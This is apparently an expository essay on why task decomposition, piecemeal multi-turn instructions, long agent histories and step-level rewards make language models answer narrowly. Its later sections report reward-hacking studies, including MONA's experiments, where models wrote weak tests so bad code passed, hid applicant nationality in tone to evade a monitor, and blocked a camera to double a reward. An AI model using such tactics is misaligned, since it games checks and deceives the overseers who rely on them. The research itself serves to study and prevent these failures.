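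Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. If "the mayor resigned because of the audit" becomes "the mayor resigned" and "there was an audit", both claims may be true even if the audit had nothing to do with the resignation. Hu and colleagues list missing relations among the errors they found, along with vague references, needless repetition and changes of meaning.

Whether splitting helped depended on the model that did the checking. On sentences from Wikipedia, FactScore's splitting raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8 to 56.9, where guessing would score 50. It lowered that of MiniCheck, a stronger one, from 80.0 to 71.1. Hu and colleagues explain this by comparing two products. Let $A_{\text{whole}}$ and $A_{\text{part}}$ be a checker's accuracy on whole passages and on separate claims, $e$ the chance that a single search brings back misleading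 evidence, and $E$ the combined chance of error from splitting and from all the extra searches. Splitting helps if

$$A_{\text{part}}(1-E) > A_{\text{whole}}(1-e)$$

Suppose $E$ is 15% and $e$ is 5%. Splitting helps a weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on passages to 80% on claims, because $0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.68$ is more than $0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.57$. It hurts a strong checker whose accuracy rises only from 90% to 94%, because $0.94 \times 0.85 \approx 0.80$ is less than $0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86$. The researchers did not measure these error rates separately, so the formula explains the pattern but does not prove its cause.

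The researchers built passages of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each into a set number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken verdicts, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Merging the verdicts also causes errors. The system in these experiments takes the harmonic mean of the claims' scores, an average that gives extra weight to low values, and accepts the passage if the result is above 0.5. If nine claims score 0.95 and the tenth scores 0.1, the mean is 0.51 and the passage passes with a claim that is almost certainly unsupported. Taking the lowest score would catch that claim, but it would also reject a sound passage whenever the checker mistakenly gave one supported claim a very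 low score.

Later work helps explain why studies disagree about splitting. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting clearly helped on one set of claims when each part came with its own matching evidence. When every part received the same evidence, chosen for the whole claim, the gain almost disappeared, and splitting made checking worse on another set of claims. Better checkers may also benefit less from splitting. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting substantially improved how well claims about numbers were checked. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), it made such checking worse, because some sub-questions dealt with side issues and distracted the model from the main point. Sampling several lines of reasoning about the whole claim already covered its different aspects.

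Many of these faults can be repaired. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for errors in FactScore's claims and revise them, balanced accuracy on a set of ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 with GPT-4o mini as the checker, slightly above the 65.3 it reached without splitting. A careful split may also do little damage. People examined how *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, had split 120 passages. They found no omissions, but 11 passages had problems, mostly minor ones such as a pronoun that no longer referred to anything.

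## Why a system given one step at a time answers narrowly

A sub-question containing a pronoun that refers to nothing is easy to repair, because any reader can see that something is missing. It is harder to notice a sub-question that makes sense on its own but is the wrong question. Some narrow answers arise because the system answering a sub-question lacks information, while others persist even when it is given the whole problem. Supplying the missing information and checking whether the answer improves can show which kind it is.

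### A sub-question in place of the purpose

Suppose a family has to be at a funeral at noon on Friday, and a travel assistant splits the trip into flight, hotel and car. The worker handling the flight receives only the question "What is the cheapest flight on Friday?" A £60 flight lands at 3 p.m. and a £95 flight lands at 9 a.m. The worker picks the £60 flight, which correctly answers the question but makes the family miss the funeral.

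A more capable worker would do no better. A family with no appointment could have led to exactly the same question, and for them the £60 flight is the right choice. The worker receives the same words in both cases, so it has no basis for answering differently. If $q$ is the sub-question and $a$ an answer, the best possible worker serves the original task with probability

$$\max_a P(a \text{ is right for the task} \mid q)$$

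If 70% of the families whose trips lead to this question can land at any hour and 30% need to arrive in the morning, a worker that sees only the question and returns one flight can be right for at most 70% of them. The worker could return both flights with their landing times and leave the choice to whoever merges the answers, but only if it guesses that the times matter. Adding a sentence about the funeral removes this limit and lets the worker object that the question is the wrong one.

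A worker given a single step answers narrowly because it doesn't receive the purpose of the whole task. How much this matters in real systems depends on how often different purposes lead to the same question, which is hard to measure. Likewise, a safety check on single requests cannot detect the purpose of a series of them, and *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that users can spread a harmful intention over several turns. Sharing the purpose with every worker, however, also spreads any misleading hint in the original task to every step.

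### A cheap first leg

A step can also turn out badly because it looked best at the time. Suppose that a courier can reach a customer by two routes. On one, a road of 2 kilometres leads to a road of 9. On the other, a road of 4 kilometres leads to a road of 3. A courier who always takes the shortest next road drives 11 kilometres instead of 7. To choose correctly, she has to compare the sums

$$c(a) + V(a)$$

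where $c(a)$ is the length of the first road $a$ and $V(a)$ is the shortest distance that remains after it. The short first road saves 2 kilometres now and costs 6 later.

Choosing the best next step is safe if each best partial solution extends to a best whole solution. For example, an engineer connecting towns by cable can keep adding the cheapest link between two groups of towns that are still separate. Any finished network without that link must join those towns by another path, which includes a link that costs at least as much. Swapping in the cheapest link therefore never makes the network more expensive, so the engineer never has to undo a choice.

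When giving change in euros, taking the largest coin that fits at each step always uses the fewest coins. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the same rule makes 6 out of 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses fewer coins. Someone looking only at the first coin can't see the problem, because whether that coin is a good choice depends on which coins can complete the sum.

A map will help the courier if she can see only the roads at the next junction, but not if she already has the map and still takes the shortest next road. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, produced the second failure in language models. In their puzzle, several paths of equal length lead away from one starting point. The model receives the start, the goal, and all the links in shuffled order, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step involves a choice, because every later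 point has just one way forward. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the path back from the goal or follow each path to its end.

During training, the model predicted each point on the path given the correct earlier points. It could therefore get every point except the first by finding the link that continued from the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's cues. Once the model had learned this shortcut, predicting the later points did not teach it to trace a path, and the first point alone was too little to learn from. In tests, the model chose a first step more or less at random and followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. With five paths, this succeeds about one time in five.

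When the researchers withheld the correct earlier points during training, the shortcut disappeared, and some models learned the task. A follow-up, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), reproduced the original failure. Accuracy on the first step of new puzzles stayed at chance, while accuracy on the training puzzles rose because the models memorised them.

These experiments cover one puzzle and one training method, and are now mainly of historical interest. A reasoning model can trace the path backwards from the goal in its chain of thought before it answers, and in that direction there are no choices to make. But the experiments do show that a model can have an entire problem in its context and still guess its first step.

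### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often say only part of what they want, which encourages a model to commit to an answer early. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects performance. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces that together held the same information. In one school mathematics problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the facts one message at a time.

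A model that answers before it is given the melting rate will output three hours. The right answer is five, since Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. The model can still correct itself when it receives this last fact, but its earlier answer is already part of the conversation.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The team tested 15 models on six kinds of task, in three conditions: the original instruction, all the pieces in one message, and one piece per message. Ten runs of each combination produced more than 200,000 conversations. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, show the pattern.

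| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Writing database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captioning a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks, compared with scores on the original instruction. When they came all at once, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring was also generous, since each conversation received the score of its best attempt and the model could try again after every message (Laban et al., 2026, the conference version of the paper).

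Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a good run (the 90th percentile of scores) with a bad run (the 10th percentile). Good runs scored only about 16% lower than with the complete instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but one conversation might succeed where another with the same facts failed. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' output reduced this inconsistency much less than it did with complete instructions.

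The number of pieces hardly mattered. With 31 instructions split into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already became unreliable at two.

By the last message of such a conversation, the model has every piece in its context, so missing information can't directly explain a wrong final answer. To test whether the pieces were just hard to find among the other messages, the team restated them, either with every new message or once at the end. The table gives average scores on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

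| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, restating all earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then all of them restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The final restatement gives the model the same facts as the single message, yet GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower with the restatement, and GPT-4o-mini scored 17.9 points lower. The difference must come from the earlier conversation. Models scored higher with the restatement than with one piece per message alone, but part of that improvement may come from the extra attempt the restatement allowed.

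Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and hold on to their earlier attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. The reasoning models' replies were about a third longer on average, and longer replies contained more assumptions that the model could later confuse with the user's requirements.

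### Whether the models' own replies are to blame

Newer models still have this problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. It shrank most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. When a conversation goes wrong, Laban recommends starting a new one with a summary of all the requests as the first message. This follows from the table, since splitting the request did little harm when the model received all the pieces together in a fresh context.

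*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) ran the test on five models. With piecemeal instructions, the average score out of 100 fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with complete instructions, but Luna's score fell less, so skill at the task doesn't guarantee that a model handles piecemeal instructions well.

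They then tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the failures. They replayed nearly 3,000 finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these outcomes would probably have changed in any rerun. When the team retested 60 of the largest effects from replacing a single reply, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs.

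Removing the replies had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely by task and model. It raised scores for calling software tools by 22.3 points and lowered them for code by 13.3, perhaps because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping. It also lowered DeepSeek's average by 14.9 points. On a smaller sample, the gain was practically the same when the word "Acknowledged" filled as much space as the original replies, so the shorter conversation doesn't explain the benefit.

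The models had every piece of the instruction, but they still did much worse than with the complete instruction, even after their own replies and any mistakes in them were removed. The replay may exaggerate this remaining gap, because some of the user's messages responded to questions that the replacement had erased. Models may also treat the last message as the task and the earlier ones as background. If so, the latest piece replaces the purpose just as an isolated sub-question does, except that here the purpose is still in the context.

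Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to any lack of capability. They report that a method for closing this gap greatly reduces the loss. The models' good scores with all the pieces in one message support this view, because they show that the same models can do the task. But working out what someone wants from a series of partial messages is also an ability, and chatbot users need models to have it. The disagreement is partly about what to count as capability. Under either account, it is advisable to gather the requirements into one statement before starting work.

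*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports the same effect beyond the original six tasks, in questions that require linking several facts, both with and without a search tool. Search improves the answers but introduces another loss, because the search tool retrieves different documents when a question is split into fragments, even if the meaning is the same.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops are weaker evidence, since the follow-up questions may be harder than the first ones.

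### Losing track of an analysis

In longer projects, users also change their minds, try something out and go back. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this, using 68 tasks built from data analyses published on Kaggle, a data science competition website. Each task has about 33 requests. The agent writes and runs code in a notebook that stays open throughout, so earlier results remain available.

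In one task, an agent looks for promising markets for Netflix over 36 requests. For the eighteenth, it must work out what would happen with a different definition of a long film, without changing the definition for later requests. For the twenty-fourth, it must take the leading markets from the twenty-third but give their scores as they stood at the twelfth, before a penalty for relying on too few directors. Each calculation is simple once the agent knows which version of the scores and definitions to use. On average, a request refers back about eleven turns.

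The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% of requests correctly, compared with 43.50% for GPT-5.4 and 41.56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Some of that fall would occur even if the agents never got worse at single steps, because errors accumulate when requests build on each other. Later requests are also harder because they depend on more earlier results and can require returning to an older version.

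Xu and colleagues used a coding agent to classify the mistakes, and people checked a sample. Between 52% and 69% of the failures, depending on the model, came from problems with the long history. In the most common type, the agent being tested handled the request correctly but used a wrong result from earlier. Agents also often used the wrong version of the analysis. They less often failed to recall earlier information, so the main difficulty was deciding which of the available information still applied.

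The agents also took fewer steps on each request as a task went on, about four fewer on average, which left fewer chances to notice an old mistake. To see whether clearing the notebook would help, the team cleared it once partway through but kept the conversation so that the agent could rebuild what it needed. Accuracy on the remaining requests rose slightly in tasks that had been going badly and fell substantially in those that had been going well.

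This pattern makes sense if clearing the notebook removes both errors and useful results, but part of it would appear even if clearing had no effect. The team grouped tasks by their original scores, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second run while unusually high ones tend to fall. The successful tasks lost a lot and the others gained only a little, so the evidence that saved results were useful is stronger than the evidence that a reset repairs mistakes.

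### Findings that are never joined

An agent may also discover every fact it needs and never combine them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs to find out why the scores were so low.

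The most common failure was making a correct observation but never using it in a plan. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its fourth action, Opus knew that one button turned the container, and by its sixth, it had seen another pour or dip the paint. It had seen what each button did, but it never worked out that it should use them together, turning the container first and then dipping it, and it scored zero.

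Success could also mislead the models. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them.

The two models failed differently. Opus tended to adopt a theory early and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas and sometimes named the right one, but didn't stick with it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring but then went on to compare the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

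These descriptions need some caution. Coding agents read the runs first and people checked their findings, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize took its reasoning from separate runs with a different set-up.

Some of the failures to combine findings may have had a simpler cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though it kept a record of moves with brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out much of the game again at each move.

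OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then improved its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI was testing its own model, and it did not repeat the experiment with the models in the May analysis. But the model and the games were the same in both conditions, so the gain must have come from what the model could keep between moves.

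Models also improved without that help. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, beating GPT-5.6 Sol's previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses to compare models from different companies. Four months after the analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, a model could combine what it had found well enough to solve many of the games, so the weakness was not a permanent limit of language models.

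On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in compact shorthand, so it could start a later move from a description of the whole game. With a second harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. At lower reasoning-effort settings, its score fell as low as 17.5% on the Standard harness but never below 96.7% on the second. Most of Astra's remaining shortfall on the Standard harness therefore came from information lost between moves. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes it easier to know what to write down than in a data analysis, where the user may later ask for an abandoned version.

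## What a model learns when single steps are rewarded

Training can also make a model answer narrowly. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Outcome supervision* scores only the final result, while *process supervision* scores the intermediate steps. Scoring steps helps the model learn where an attempt went wrong, but it may also teach the model to prefer whatever looks good at the moment.

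### From a label to a reward

Software can score a model's final answer to a school mathematics problem by comparing it with the known answer. It can't score the intermediate steps this way, so in the early experiments people had to read and label them. Training needs far more scores than people can provide, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's labels and use its predictions as scores.

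*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each attempt, meaning a false step or one the model would have to undo to reach the solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 attempts. For the outcome-supervised reward model, every step in an attempt had the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right.

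These labels give the model different goals. If $h$ is the work so far and $a$ the next step, a model that follows the outcome-supervised scores picks the step that maximises

$$P(\text{final answer will be right} \mid h, a)$$

and a model that follows the process-supervised scores picks the step that maximises

$$P(\text{all steps so far are correct} \mid h, a)$$

The second expression does not account for whether a correct step is useful, so a true but pointless step can score as high as the key idea.

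To train on step scores, the team had the model write 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. The model then learned to imitate the finished solutions. With the outcome-supervised reward model, it wrote 96 complete solutions and learned to imitate the one with the highest score. In the simplest version, it learned to imitate solutions that reached the right answer, without using a reward model.

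| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then outcome-supervised reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process-supervised reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on right answers alone gave nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but more of those answers came with faulty reasoning. One correct answer, about how many face masks a man uses in two days, included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are rough because annotators often disagreed. One of these figures, 19.8%, becomes 7.9% if both annotators had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

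The outcome-supervised reward model did about as well as the process-supervised one, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

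*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. OpenAI had labellers rate 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions from a model based on GPT-4. A reward model trained on these ratings scored each new solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose among many attempts at each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, it was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

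Those reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also trained small ones on the same solutions, labelled by the large reward model. Process supervision still did better. But Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training is a harder test, because it pushes a model towards whatever the reward model overrates. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* says nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

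### A detour that looks like a waste of time

Multiplying the step scores can favour short solutions over careful ones. If a solution has ten steps and the reward model gives each a 98% chance of being correct, the product is 0.82. Adding ten steps that check the work, each also scored at 98%, lowers the product to 0.67, even if the checks make the final answer more reliable.

Step scores can also discourage a step whose benefit comes later. Suppose a software agent must fix a bug. It can immediately change the line that looks wrong, or it can first write a test that reproduces the bug. A judge scores each step from 0 to 1, and a successful fix is worth 1 at the end.

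| First step | Score now | Expected reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the suspicious line | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Write a test | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

An agent trained to maximise the total score learns to write the test. If training credits each step only with its own score, the agent learns to change the line instead, like the courier who always took the shortest next road. The judge can prevent this by giving the test a bonus for what it makes possible. Any bonus above 0.2 is enough, so the agent can still learn to write the test even if the judge underestimates its real advantage of 0.5.

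Scoring steps doesn't have to make a model short-sighted. The effect depends on whether training also credits a step with later rewards and whether the step's score accounts for what comes after it. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that typical reward models may not account for later steps when they score an unfinished solution. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing the best-scored candidate after every step, rather than among complete solutions, raised the rate of wrong answers by one or two percentage points. This small increase suggests that short-sightedness matters little in school arithmetic, where good steps rarely look unhelpful at first.

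### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek set step rewards aside when it trained its first reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an experimental version, R1-Zero, learned from simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the software compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the group:

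$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a right attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. Then $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a false start that the model later corrects gets as much as the line with the answer.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried alternatives. Someone scoring one step at a time might well have marked down many of these detours. But this freedom also made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek rewarded the later R1 model for keeping to one language, which improved readability but slightly lowered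 performance.

DeepSeek avoided reward models in reasoning tasks mainly because of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. The problem affected reward models for both outcomes and steps, and retraining them took a lot of resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two further reasons why DeepSeek gave up an early attempt at step rewards. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. R1-Zero showed that a model can learn long, self-correcting reasoning without step rewards, though DeepSeek's abandoned attempt doesn't prove that they can't work.

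### Where step rewards stand in 2026

Researchers have since found cheaper ways to label steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one method in which a model continues from a given step many times, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If 18 of 20 succeed, the step scores 0.9. These labels account for what happens after the step, so in the bug example they would favour writing the test. But they are based on measured outcomes, so any flaw in the measurement carries over to the labels. *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from Lean, a language in which software can check a proof line by line.

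Reward models have become better at finding mistakes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on whether final answers were right. Its average F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the faulty step in a solution, rose from 77.7 to 85.2. That score beat a specialised 72-billion-parameter reward model, but not OpenAI's older o1-mini.

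It is still easier for a reward model to find mistakes in existing solutions than to withstand a model that learns to exploit its scores. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that step rewards make learning more efficient, but that a model trained directly on them can exploit quirks of the reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks whether each step's output has the required form. This check is much harder to fool, but an output can have the right form and still be useless for the task.

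Most research on step rewards concerns mathematics and other formal reasoning, according to *PRO-Step* (2026). That paper extends step rewards to answering questions using document search, where a judge has to check both the logic of each step and whether the documents support it. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a judge to check the steps of biology laboratory protocols.

### Short-sighted on purpose

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use short-sightedness as a safety measure against *multi-step* reward hacking, where an early step sets up a later one to earn an undeserved reward. For example, the agent repairing the bug could also change an obscure setting that makes every later test pass.

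MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step without credit for what happens later. Instead, an overseer estimates how useful the step will be, and this estimate becomes part of its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the step $a$ that maximises

$$r(a) + \mathbb{E}[\text{later rewards}]$$

while MONA picks the step that maximises

$$r(a) + r^A(a)$$

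where $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The table adds the new option and some plausible approval scores.

| First step | Score now | Expected reward later | Ordinary total | Overseer's approval | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the suspicious line | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Write a test | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Change the obscure setting | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

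The agent learns to cheat under ordinary training but to write the test under MONA. The overseer can prevent the cheat without recognising it, as long as they see no particular benefit in changing the setting. The drawback is that a brilliant step nobody understands would get the same scores as the cheat. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

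The team tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that each test was valid and correct but ignored whether the tests together covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

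In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher's income and expenses gave her "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while the same figures left an otherwise identical English teacher with "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

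The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the code.

The third setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent could block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to do this, while an agent trained with MONA and accurate approval completed the task as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they could still find one that worked without leading the agent to block the camera.

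In the first two settings, MONA used the same scores as ordinary training, so the improvement came from removing credit for later rewards. The settings are small, though, with only two steps in each language task. The researchers had also told the programming model to write bad code at first, so that training would have something to improve.

MONA does not prevent single-step cheats, such as code that prints the answers the tests expect. The model also still has a reason to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because ordinary monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

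The source of the approval matters a great deal. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had an unchanging copy of the model finish the task, and they based their approval of the summary on the result. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. For the same reason, MONA can't use labels made by counting successful continuations, even though they are easy to produce. These labels reward any step that tends to lead to success, whether it is a useful detour or a hidden cheat.

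### Whether an overseer can supply the foresight

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the broader case for process supervision in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). They argue that for many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, nobody can wait for the outcome. People trust such work when they understand why each part makes sense, as engineers trusted the plan for deploying the James Webb Space Telescope. They also argue that a capable enough system trained on outcomes will eventually game the measure of those outcomes. For example, Uesato and colleagues suggest that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction might influence them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

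Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that developers have a strong incentive to train on final results instead. Once a system has meaningful parts, training them all together on the final result can almost always improve a given measure. The parts then adapt to each other, and soon nobody can interpret them separately. DeepSeek's success with outcome rewards three years later illustrates this incentive.

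Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, examines Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, which Byrnes later identified with MONA. He agrees that it avoids accidentally rewarding a system for actions such as gaining money or influence, but doubts that it prevents the system from wanting such things. An overseer approves steps partly because of their long-term consequences, so a system that cares about those consequences will often propose steps the overseer likes. Training would then reinforce the system's long-term aims, and in an unfamiliar situation the system might act on them before anyone could correct it.

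His other main objection is that the method would sacrifice too much capability. Suppose that a system designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. An overseer who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether this is an excellent question. Because the system optimizes only for approval, her scores have to pick out the one proposal that advances the project from perhaps a thousand that sound just as sensible. To do that, she might have to redo much of the work. Byrnes expects the problem to be especially bad for steps that only gather information, since their value depends on what the system has already worked out.

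Farquhar and colleagues offer a partial answer. An overseer can often judge a plan that she couldn't have produced, and the system can explain its proposal before she scores it, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead her. She could also consult a research team or a prediction market. But traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheat. Training could also count rewards from a few steps ahead, which requires less foresight from the overseer but allows cheats that span those steps.

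The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because judging a loan summary or a set of tests requires little history. Byrnes assumes that future systems will learn much more through reinforcement than from human text, and he says his objections may have good answers he hasn't found. His point about context applies whatever the system's motives are, since even an honest step gets a low score if the overseer can't see its purpose.

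### Rewarding a checklist

Many tasks have neither a checkable answer nor an agreed series of steps. For these, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have a model judge each item. Rewarding the share of items satisfied gives more detailed feedback than a single overall mark, but it can lead to the same narrowness as step rewards. If the rubric for the family's trip to the funeral has ten equally weighted items, one of which is arriving before noon, a plan that satisfies the other nine scores 0.9 even though the family misses the funeral. A plan that gets them there on time but omits two minor details scores only 0.8. Developers can fix this by giving no reward to any plan that arrives late, provided that whoever writes the rubric knows the purpose of the trip.

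In MONA's programming experiment, every test could be valid and correct while the set failed to cover the task, because coverage depends on the whole set. Under ordinary training, the model learned to exploit this gap.

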